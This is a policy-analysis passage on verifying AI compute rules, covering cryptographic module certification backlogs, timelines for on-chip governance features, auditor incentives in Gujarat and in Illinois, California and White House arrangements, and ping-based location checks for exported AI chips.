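- The certificate expired after two years instead of five. The company could gain the other three years by submitting a follow-up report before the expiry date. Otherwise the module moved to a "historical" list.

CMVP staff reviewed these modules "only for completeness", according to NIST's *Caveats*. They checked that the laboratory had filed everything but postponed checking whether it was correct. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, from the accredited laboratory atsec, describes the result as reduced assurance.

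People disagree about how much interim validation helped. An April 2026 update of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* says it greatly sped up processing. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation from another testing company, says it did not significantly shorten timelines. Both may be right, because interim validation cleared old applications, but a module submitted in February 2024 was not eligible and still had to queue.

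Lawlor estimated in October 2025 that the wait in the queue was 13 to 15 months, compared with 2 to 4 months of actual testing, and that the whole programme had about 15 people. Individual records show the same imbalance. sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE* lists a 329-day wait before review began on a security chip from Amazon's data centres, followed by 48 days of review and comments. sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* lists a 250-day wait for an Intel networking module and 91 days for the rest of the process.

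Dividing the number of products in the queue by the number completed each month gives a forecast of the wait. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process and 7 validations in August and September 2025. At 3.5 a month, clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

The programme must have become much faster since then. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) for 23 November included 183 modules, 174 of them by name. Only 12 of the named modules were waiting for a review to start, and 8 of those had waited less than four weeks. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had waited since 2025. Reviewers may not have caused that delay, because a review cannot start until the laboratory pays a fee.

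Some of the speed came from reviewing less. Lawlor reports that the CMVP planned to cut the queue by giving some modules, such as simple software, a narrower review, so a shorter queue is weak evidence that the programme now does the same work faster. NIST is also trying to automate parts of the review. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that identifies missing evidence for a laboratory before anyone reads the report.

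The backlog also affected companies that had followed the rules for years. Certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to the historical list on 21 September 2026, so agencies may keep those modules in existing systems but not put them in new ones. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules still in review under the new standard. It allowed cloud companies whose replacement module was still in review to keep the old module or switch early to the uncertified one, but required them to record either choice as an open vulnerability.

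### Features that chips do not yet have

On-chip governance features would let a chip report what it is doing, or stop working without a valid licence. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years of technical work to build the hardware security for these features. Ansari cites the same range and adds about 4 years for the chips to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Both appear to rely on a single study, so their agreement adds little support for the estimate.

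The CNAS estimate of 18 months looks optimistic. A programme manager at DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, said that a modern chip takes six to nine months to design and twice as long if it has to be secure. Design alone could therefore take the full 18 months, before any testing or manufacturing. The 18 months also begin only when firms start serious work, and on-chip compute meters were still at the research stage more than two years after the estimate. A legal deadline, such as the one the Chip Security Act sets for location checks, can't make the engineering faster.

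Meanwhile, companies keep installing chips without the feature. Suppose that:

- there are 10 million AI chips today, and the number doubles every year;
- from a certain date, every new chip has a working feature;
- nobody adds the feature to older chips, and nobody retires them.

The table compares a feature that starts today with one that starts in two years.

| Years from now | All chips (millions) | Without the feature, if it starts now | Without the feature, if it starts in two years |
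|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 million (100%) | 10 million (100%) |
| 1 | 20 | 10 million (50%) | 20 million (100%) |
| 2 | 40 | 10 million (25%) | 40 million (100%) |
| 3 | 80 | 10 million (13%) | 40 million (50%) |
| 4 | 160 | 10 million (6%) | 40 million (25%) |
| 6 | 640 | 10 million (2%) | 40 million (6%) |

A two-year delay leaves four times as many chips without the feature. Once the feature arrives, the share of chips without it halves each year, falling to 6% after four years. This is consistent with Ansari's figure of four years for the feature to spread. A four-year delay would leave 160 million chips without the feature.

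The falling share of older chips does not by itself make a training run harder to hide. A hidden run needs perhaps 10,000 chips, and the 40 million older chips are enough for 4,000 clusters of that size, however many newer chips exist. The feature makes hiding a run harder only when older chips become scarce or too slow to be worth running.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the number of chips grew by half each year instead of doubling, a two-year delay would leave 2.25 times as many chips without the feature, but their share of all chips would fall by only a third each year. If one in five new chips came from a manufacturer that left the feature out, the uncovered share would never fall below 20%. Retiring old chips helps the verifier. If owners scrapped every chip after five years, none without the feature would be left five years after the feature was introduced. But if owners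 sell their old chips, those chips stay in use, possibly somewhere the verifier cannot see.

### Interim measures

A verifier with no certificates to rely on still has several options, each with a cost and a way of failing.

**Retained logs** are the cheapest option. If 10,000 chips each record 100 bytes a minute about their activity, a year of logs takes up about half a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. The operator could edit the logs before the audit, but it can make edits detectable by sending the verifier a daily cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The hash doesn't reveal the contents of the logs, and it can't show whether they were accurate when the operator wrote them. The operator also has to keep the logs until the chip feature they stand in for is widespread. If that takes five and a half to eight years,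 an operator that deletes logs after five years will destroy the earliest ones too soon.

Inspecting uncertified sites costs more. At the $20,000 a visit assumed earlier, visiting each of 20 sites four times a year would cost $1.6 million annually and still miss most 29-day violations while they were in progress. As with other targeted inspections, some visits should still go to the remaining sites.

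**Limits on scale** make those inspections more effective because a run on fewer chips takes longer. A run that takes 29 days on 10,000 chips would take 145 days on 2,000. With four visits a year, capping each uncertified site at 2,000 chips raises the chance of catching the run in progress from 22% to 72%. An honest operator that has already installed 10,000 chips would have to leave 8,000 idle, losing about $140 million a year in revenue if each earns $2 an hour. The cap fails if a developer spreads the run over five sites, perhaps under different company names, so the verifier should apply one cap to everything under the same ultimate owner.

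**Retrofits** reduce the number of chips without a feature. CNAS suggests that firmware updates, which change the software built into a chip, could add an early version of an operating licence to exported chips in the short term. If an update reached 30 of the 40 million uncovered chips in the example, it would cancel the effect of the two-year delay. Updates cost little per chip, but CNAS notes that today's commercial security features are not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Owners can also refuse the update, and those with something to hide are the most likely to do so, so the verifier should first inspect the owners who refuse. CNAS's next step is tamper-evident hardware, which keeps a mark of any interference for an inspector to find, but existing chips would have to be replaced to get it.

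Provisional certificates with an expiry date let products into use before the full review. They save reviewers time at first but require a second review later. According to NIST, an interim certificate from the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) stays active until staff finish reviewing the follow-up report, so a company that files just before the deadline keeps its certificate for as long as that review takes. If hundreds of certificates expire in the same few months, the backlog can return and the regulator will be under pressure to extend them all, so staggering the expiry dates would help.

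Reviewing a few provisional certificates in full straight away would also help. If 10 out of 200 laboratory reports have a serious fault, a random sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. Laboratories would also know that someone might read any report closely.

### The operators' case against waiting

Operators object that a rule against deploying anything uncertified stops safe products as well as unsafe ones. The CMVP's records largely support this objection. Amazon's chip spent 329 days, or 87% of its time on the list, waiting for someone to start the review, and nobody learned anything about its security in that time. Celi and colleagues, several of whom work at NIST, concede that the time for testing and validation is "often incompatible with industry requirements". Waiting can even reduce security if a company keeps using an older module because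 the improved one has no certificate yet.

A similar wait at a data centre would be far more expensive. A site with 10,000 chips that stood idle for 329 days would lose about $158 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the review would stop a serious violation at one site in 50, each violation would have to cause more than $7.9 billion in harm to justify the wait. Few export or reporting violations are that harmful, although a regulator might believe that a large concealed training run would be.

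Reviewers are cheap by comparison. Hiring fifteen more at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $3.75 million a year and double the CMVP's estimated staff. So the operators have a strong case against waiting in a queue for review, but not against waiting for testing. Until someone has tested a product, the claim that it is safe is only another declaration. Operators allowed to deploy before testing also have little reason to apply early or answer the laboratory's questions quickly.

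A regulator could reasonably allow a product into use once an accredited laboratory has passed it, while limiting the scale of deployment until the official review is finished. It makes more sense for exports to wait for that review, because a regulator can inspect or switch off an uncertified data centre in its own country but is unlikely to recover chips from abroad if they later fail.

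## Choosing auditors who report what they find

An audit is a structured examination of records, systems and sites by someone other than the staff responsible for them. Private auditors and accredited laboratories can do work that regulators lack the staff for, but the company under examination often chooses and pays them. A competent auditor may still choose not to report a violation it finds, and whether it reports depends a good deal on terms set before the work starts.

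### The terms of an audit

An operator that appoints its own auditor can pick a lenient one or replace a strict one the following year. The regulator could appoint the auditor instead, or draw a name by lot from an approved list so that lobbying can't influence the selection.

Operators usually bear the cost of an audit whether or not they pay the auditor directly, but direct payment gives the auditor a reason to please them. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $2 million a year and hopes to keep the contract for five years. When it writes its first report, $8 million in future fees depends on the developer's goodwill, even if the contract doesn't tie payment to the findings. If five developers each paid $2 million a year into a fund that the regulator used to pay auditors, they would spend the same amount, but no auditor would lose income by annoying one of them.

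Access largely determines what an auditor can test. An auditor can check whether a declaration is correct using files the operator has selected. To check whether it is complete, the auditor needs the raw records, such as the full job log, and the right to choose which parts to read.

The standard should be specific enough for two auditors to reach the same answer. "Below 10^25 FLOP" is not specific enough, because the 30-day run in the earlier example fell above or below that limit depending on the assumed utilisation. Under a better standard, auditors would take utilisation from the training logs and use a specified peak speed.

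The regulator should receive the report at the same time as the operator. If the operator sees the report first, it can argue for changes, and the regulator may never learn what the auditor originally wrote.

Someone also has to check the auditor, preferably by repeating a random share of its work. A second team can recount the chips in the same racks a week after the first count. It can repeat a review of old logs only if it has copies of what the first team read, so the audit terms should require somebody to keep those copies.

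### Documents and systems

An auditor can review a company's documents to judge whether its policies and records match the rule, or test its systems to see whether its controls work. The two kinds of audit can produce similar-looking reports.

For example, a developer's policy might require written approval for any training job above 10^24 FLOP. An auditor who reads documents finds 12 such jobs and 12 signed approvals, and reports compliance. An auditor who tests the system submits a job of that size without approval and checks whether the scheduling software starts it. If it does, the 12 approvals are weak evidence of compliance, because other large jobs could have run without approval.

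A good audit includes both document review and testing. Reviewing documents is cheaper and can cover a whole year, while a test shows how the system behaves on one day. A verifier should read the report's description of the method before its conclusion, because a phrase like "We reviewed the developer's policies" usually means that nobody tried to get around them.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to commission pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment there covering 473 plants.

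Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half of the plants, selected at random, the researchers and the state regulator changed several terms together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
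- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

The other plants kept the existing system, which was largely corrupt. Their auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The Texas permit estimates clustered in a similar way, but here the researchers also had a second measurement, which showed that the figures were false.

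Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully for the plants on the new terms, so the improvement did not come simply from assigning more honest firms.

Plants audited on the new terms also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. The average effect was modest: in a bell-shaped distribution, it would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. But the researchers had changed only how auditors worked, and the plants' legal limits stayed the same.

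The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the adequate fee and the repeat measurements, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Repeat measurements might have been enough on their own, or might have achieved little if plants had still chosen their auditors. The accuracy pay was introduced for the whole group in the second year, so its effect can't be separated from those of other changes between the years, including auditors' growing experience of being re-checked. A regulator that copies only one of the terms can't assume it will get an 80% reduction, or even a proportional share of it.

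Compute audits would also be harder to repeat, because a finished training run can be checked only through records, whereas a second team could return to the same chimney and take another reading. With a handful of developers and perhaps four qualified audit firms, a developer could guess its next auditor fairly often, although it still couldn't choose one.

### Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its terms, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, leave the developer with much of the control that plants had in Gujarat.

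Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but the developer retains an auditor every year and can choose a different one after a bad report. Illinois could have paid auditors from a central pool without much new administration, because the Act already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it.

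The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the auditor may have to read them on the developer's premises, and the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets but make the audit hard to repeat later.

The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in the safety of frontier models, but no authority accredits them. The Act's penalties apply to developers, so an auditor who signs a false report would have to be punished under another law.

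The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes material deviations and assesses internal controls in detail. The report also has to list the staff involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kind of information reviewed. Listing the kind of information should help outsiders tell whether the auditor tested anything or only read policies.

The Act does not require the auditor to send its findings to the state. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If those offices ask to see the report, the Act gives them access "with redactions". The developer must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

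A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If an honest audit would cost $2 million and end in a damaging report, skipping the first one might well be cheaper.

The audit does not cover compute. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act on safety frameworks, risk reports and truthful statements, but the threshold of 10^26 operations appears only in the definitions, so no auditor would contradict a developer that wrongly claims to be below it. The audit comes closest to hardware when it covers cybersecurity, because the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights. An auditor could reasonably visit a data centre to test that protection, but would have no reason to count the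 chips.

Nobody can yet judge how the audits work in practice, because the duty does not start until 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes the delay as roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published report could come long after the duty starts.

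### California

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary mark of expertise, and AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The companies they assess may pay them reasonable market rates, but the amount may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending these organisations, for instance over misleading reports or conflicts of interest. Each organisation files an annual report on its methods and funding, not on the companies it assessed.

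The Office of Sen. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The framework may help developers find competent auditors, but the law explicitly does not require them to hire one. Their main incentive may be that an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

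AB 1405 has more force. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the client in the past 12 months. They must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, which could be difficult if a developer forbids copying, as Illinois allows.

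One strength of the required report is that the auditor has to describe anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. If an operator withheld three months of job logs, the auditor should disclose that in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it or send it to the state.

Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore give a client a clean report and apply for a job there days later.

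The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. Unlike the Gujarat system, the agency waits for complaints instead of re-checking a random sample. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

Neither law mentions chips or training compute. SB 53 doesn't require a compute figure either, so an auditor checking compliance with it has no such figure to test.

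### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document with four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and board oversight.

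The outside auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Taken literally, this requires testing the systems, which many audits of policies don't do. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the accord doesn't give the government a copy of the report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

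The companies have since agreed to dates. After they met with officials on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they should audit against are set. In that case, their first reports will probably cover each company's own rules more than a shared minimum.

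The accord's controls concern what models can do and whether they gain access to systems in unintended ways. They don't cover chip counts, data centres or training compute, even though Nvidia signed.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had separately committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who is present every week could see a training run in progress, which occasional inspectors rarely do. This would help verify compliance with compute rules only if the evaluator could read the job logs as well as test the models. However, evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them.

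For either company, a verifier should ask who the evaluators are, when they started, who can dismiss them, and whether they can report a concern to a regulator without permission.

The table compares the formal arrangements with the reformed system in Gujarat.

| Term | Gujarat reform | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | Random assignment | Developer | Client | Company |
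| Who pays | Central pool, fixed fee | Developer, not by result | Client, not by result under SB 813 | Not specified |
| Access | Measurements at the plant | Materials reasonably necessary, with security limits | No right of access; report must describe gaps | Not specified |
| Standard | Legal pollution limits | Accepted auditing standards, unnamed | Recognised industry standards, where available | Companies to develop |
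| Who sees the report | Regulator | Public and state, with redactions | Client | Board committee |
| Who checks the auditor | Independent staff repeat measurements | Nobody specified | State agency or accountancy board, after complaints | Nobody specified |
| Covers chips or compute | Not applicable | No | No | No |

### Accredited export auditors

For export controls, an audit would have to cover hardware. In a guide for the think tank IAPS, Avellar recommends checks that BIS, the exporter, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could carry out. No such accreditation exists yet. Avellar argues that accreditation could help enforcement grow despite BIS's limited resources, and refers to an IAPS report by Aarne and Grunewald, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, for details.

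BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, so that the exporter pays for it instead of the government. If 50 accredited teams each made 90 visits a year, the rate assumed earlier for BIS's own officers, they would make 4,500 visits, compared with the earlier estimate of 225 visits by officers to buyers of AI chips. At $20,000 a visit, the audits would cost exporters $90 million a year. BIS could use its own 225 visits to re-check 5% of the auditors' work, but its officers would then have no time for other visits to those buyers. They would also have to follow up the auditors' findings because, as Avellar points out, the checks detect violations but do not enforce anything by themselves.

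Nvidia's board has created a committee on national security and export controls that will meet at least quarterly and work with independent outside experts, according to Republic World's *NVIDIA Sets Up New Board Committee to Oversee National Security*. The committee may improve the company's own compliance, but BIS neither accredits the experts nor routinely receives their findings.

Conflicts of interest are the most serious objection to accredited auditors. In the Super Micro case, the buyer allegedly paid for an auditor's entertainment. Supporters can reply that BIS could adopt the Gujarat terms, which are random assignment, a central pool and repeat visits.

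The threat of losing accreditation works better against habitual leniency than against a single large bribe. Suppose accreditation is worth $2.5 million in future profits to an audit firm, BIS re-checks 5% of visits, and a re-check exposes a false report 80% of the time. A firm that falsifies 20 reports has a 56% chance of losing its accreditation, while a firm that falsifies one has a 4% chance. The expected loss from one false report is therefore $100,000, which a smuggler who stands to gain $10 million can easily cover. Even if BIS re-checked every visit, that expected loss would be only $2 million. For large shipments, BIS would also need to assign auditors too late for the buyer to approach them, and prosecutors would need to pursue auditors who lie.

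Another objection, and a fair one for audits of model safety, is that few people have the expertise. Those audits require specialists whom developers also want to hire. Counting servers, comparing serial numbers and running a short calculation take less training, so BIS could use firms that already do stocktaking and equipment inspection. Their auditors would still need to recognise a convincing dummy server, and BIS could test applicants by hiding a few dummies among real servers. If BIS started with only the largest shipments, the first accredited teams could meet the demand.

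Operators may also object that an auditor who visits several competitors could leak their secrets. Auditors can limit what they see, because a chip count doesn't require access to customers' data or model weights. They can also leave sensitive evidence under seal at the site, where a second team can examine it later. These measures protect less against an auditor who remembers the size and layout of a cluster, so BIS would probably have to bar auditors from consulting for companies in the same business.

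Liability is harder to settle, because few firms would apply if they had to pay for every violation they missed. Suppose one audit in 1,000 misses a diversion that leads to a $100 million penalty. Full liability would add $100,000 to the expected cost of each visit, five times the assumed price of the visit. A cap of $2 million would reduce the added cost to $2,000, and BIS could remove the cap for auditors who lied or skipped required checks.

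Exporters might treat a clean audit as protection against prosecution. An exporter could commission an audit in March, ignore a warning in June, and then use the March report to claim that it knew nothing. BIS could follow SB 813 and treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A careful exporter would still benefit from a clean report, but one that ignored later warnings would have to explain why.

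## Verifying where chips are

Even an honest auditor can confirm only where chips were on the day of the visit, and paperwork does not reliably show where they go between visits. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China using documents for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Location verification would let a verifier check a chip's position remotely and often. The leading method, ping-based location verification, times a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place.

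### How a ping limits distance

A check has four steps:

1. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in it and keeps the matching public key on file.
2. A trusted server at a known address, known as a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the timer, and the verifier uses the public key to check that the reply came from the right chip.

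The number is new each time, so the owner can't record an old reply and play it back. And since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × (t − s) / 2

Here v is the speed of the signal, t is the measured delay and s is the shortest time in which the chip could sign. The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in ordinary glass fibre. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds and the verifier sets s to zero, the chip is within 1,500 km assuming the vacuum speed, or 1,000 km assuming ordinary fibre. The larger figure is safer because radio links and some newer cables carry signals at close to the vacuum speed of light.

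Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the operator declares that a chip is in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state, less than 100 km away. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland is about 2,200 km away.

| Reply arrives within | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance in fibre | Rules out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
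| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | Only if the signal used ordinary fibre |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | No |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | No |

A chip in Johor could in theory respond in about 1 millisecond, but cables take detours and data queues at busy routers. If this adds 20 milliseconds, the verifier can no longer rule out that the chip is in China.

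Network delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the verifier can repeat the ping and keep the fastest reply. If one ping in five avoids the congestion, 20 pings have a 99% chance of including a fast one. A chip in Shenzhen would fail all 20. A relay in Malaysia would not help the smuggler, because the random number would still have to travel to the chip in China and back.

Signing time is harder to account for. If signing takes 30 milliseconds and the verifier subtracts nothing, it can't rule out that a chip right next to the landmark is 4,500 km away. If the verifier subtracts 30 milliseconds, an owner who finds a way to sign in 15 can keep the chip up to 2,250 km farther away than the verifier calculates.

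### How accurate it is

With several landmarks, the verifier knows the chip is somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap. Pings usually show only a region, so El Español's comparison to Apple's Find My, which can show the street a phone is on, is too generous.

Published accuracy figures vary widely. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation supporting the bill of that name, claims a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km). IAPS's 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a range from about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and other conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says only that the precision is relatively low.

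Half of the errors are also larger than the 97 km median. An estimate is weaker evidence than the maximum distance in the table because it depends on how fast traffic normally travels. If ordinary traffic covers 100 km per millisecond, a 20-millisecond round trip suggests that the chip is 1,000 km away. But an owner who leases dark fibre, a private cable free of other traffic, could get the same round-trip time from 2,000 km away. IAPS warns about this trick. A verifier can use estimates to notice that a chip has probably moved, but should rely on the maximum distance when deciding whether to clear an owner.

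Export rules don't require a chip's exact position. IAPS distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from the anti-smuggling problem of showing that it is not in a restricted country. The second problem is much easier, especially for chips in Malaysia or Singapore, which are far from China.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that verifying a chip's location by timing its replies is harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China, assuming signals travel at the speed of light. The landmark would have to be very close to the data centre, and the chip would have to sign its reply almost instantly or in a precisely known time. For such sites, a verifier is probably better off sending an inspector.

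GPS is far more precise, but IAPS says someone can fake the signals with about $200 of equipment, and satellite reception is unreliable inside a data centre. Internet addresses and nearby wifi networks are also easy to falsify.

### What the options cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In the think tank's 2026 guide, Avellar still puts the firmware work below $1 million but adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. That is much more than the first estimate but still cheap, since the upper figure comes to $12.50 per chip a year if spread over a million exported chips.

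Inspections can compete with pings on price only at large sites. At the $20,000 a visit assumed earlier, monthly inspections cost $24 per chip a year at a site with 10,000 chips, but $30,000 per chip for a buyer with a single eight-chip server. Pings therefore save the most money on small, scattered buyers, whom inspectors rarely reach.

This may help explain why inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings in simulations by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The simulations were published with *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations". He says location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

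CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria described earlier. For now, only physical inspections and pings do. Besides video, the researchers rejected inventory software, GPS, network-based methods and mail-in inspections, in which an owner sends chips away for someone to examine.

Avellar is more positive about random return requests, a version of the mail-in method, and rates their effectiveness as high. The verifier names a few serial numbers and gives the owner a short time to send those chips back. An owner who had sold the chips in China would have to recover them within days. The method seems useful against ordinary resale. However, the verifier would need to make about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of catching a buyer who has diverted 1% of a large order, and honest operators would lose the use of every chip they sent back.

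Pings are cheap only if they work on unmodified chips, which engineers have shown is possible on Nvidia's H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team built a prototype in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had rated the feasibility of ping-based tracking as high but estimated that it would take two to four years. Both timelines can be right, because a prototype running on a cooperative owner's chip is far simpler than a worldwide network of secure landmarks that has withstood smugglers' attempts to fool it.

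### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. As Avellar notes, the method shows little about the location of chips in transit or in a warehouse, when smugglers have the best opportunity to divert them.

A chip's silence is also ambiguous, because chips go silent during repairs and network faults. Suppose 1% of a buyer's 10,000 chips are silent at any time for these reasons. If the buyer diverts 100 chips to China, the verifier sees about 200 silent chips instead of 100, and can't tell from the pings which ones were diverted.

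A missing reply is more informative when the chip had a deadline to respond. A licence could require each chip to respond within 60 days of delivery and every two weeks after that, with an explanation for each exception. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China in April and May 2025. Under a 60-day rule, the missing replies would have raised an alarm by the end of July, months before BIS inspected the buyer in December. Dummy servers with convincing labels would not have prevented the alarm, because they can't sign replies.

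The buyer could still have asked for more time, perhaps by saying its data centre was unfinished. BIS would then have had to grant an extension or send someone to look at the crates. Some honest operators keep their chips off the internet for security and would need inspections instead.

### Stolen keys and fingerprints

A correct reply shows that the chip's key is near the landmark, but the chip may be elsewhere. A skilled attacker with physical access may be able to extract the key. The owner could then send the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to reply in its place, and the replies would arrive as quickly as if the chip were still there. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the security system protecting these keys to resist advanced physical attacks.

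The cost of an attack matters more than whether it is possible. If a smuggler makes $15,000 on each chip, location pings still stop the trade when extracting a key costs $20,000, but not when it costs $500. The cost could fall quickly once someone has worked out the method and can repeat it on thousands of identical chips.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by the slight physical differences that imperfect manufacturing creates between chips of the same model. These differences are harder to copy than a stored key. In their test, many parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms a fingerprint. The verifier supplies a starting number, or seed, that changes the race, so an old fingerprint is useless for a new seed.

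The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the test 20 times on each, ten times with each of two seeds, making 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as a reference and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip correctly 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

These are good results for a small experiment, but telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling 100,000 apart. A 1.2% error rate would also produce 1,200 false mismatches in each round of checks on 100,000 chips. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

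Timing may be the bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and 1% of that is 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km by fibre and back. An owner who made the calculation run 1% faster, for instance by raising the chip's clock speed, could therefore hide a move from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Tee and Happel recognise this danger but give no figure for how much the run time varies. Fingerprinting might help show which chip answered, but it does not yet work as part of a precise distance check.

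The manufacturer also has to record a chip's fingerprints before selling it, using a new seed for each later check. Weekly checks for five years need 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, recording takes about 1.7 hours per chip, or about $3.40 at $2 per chip-hour, so cost is not an obstacle. But chips already abroad have no recorded fingerprints, and someone would have to verify where they are before recording any.

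### The Chip Security Act

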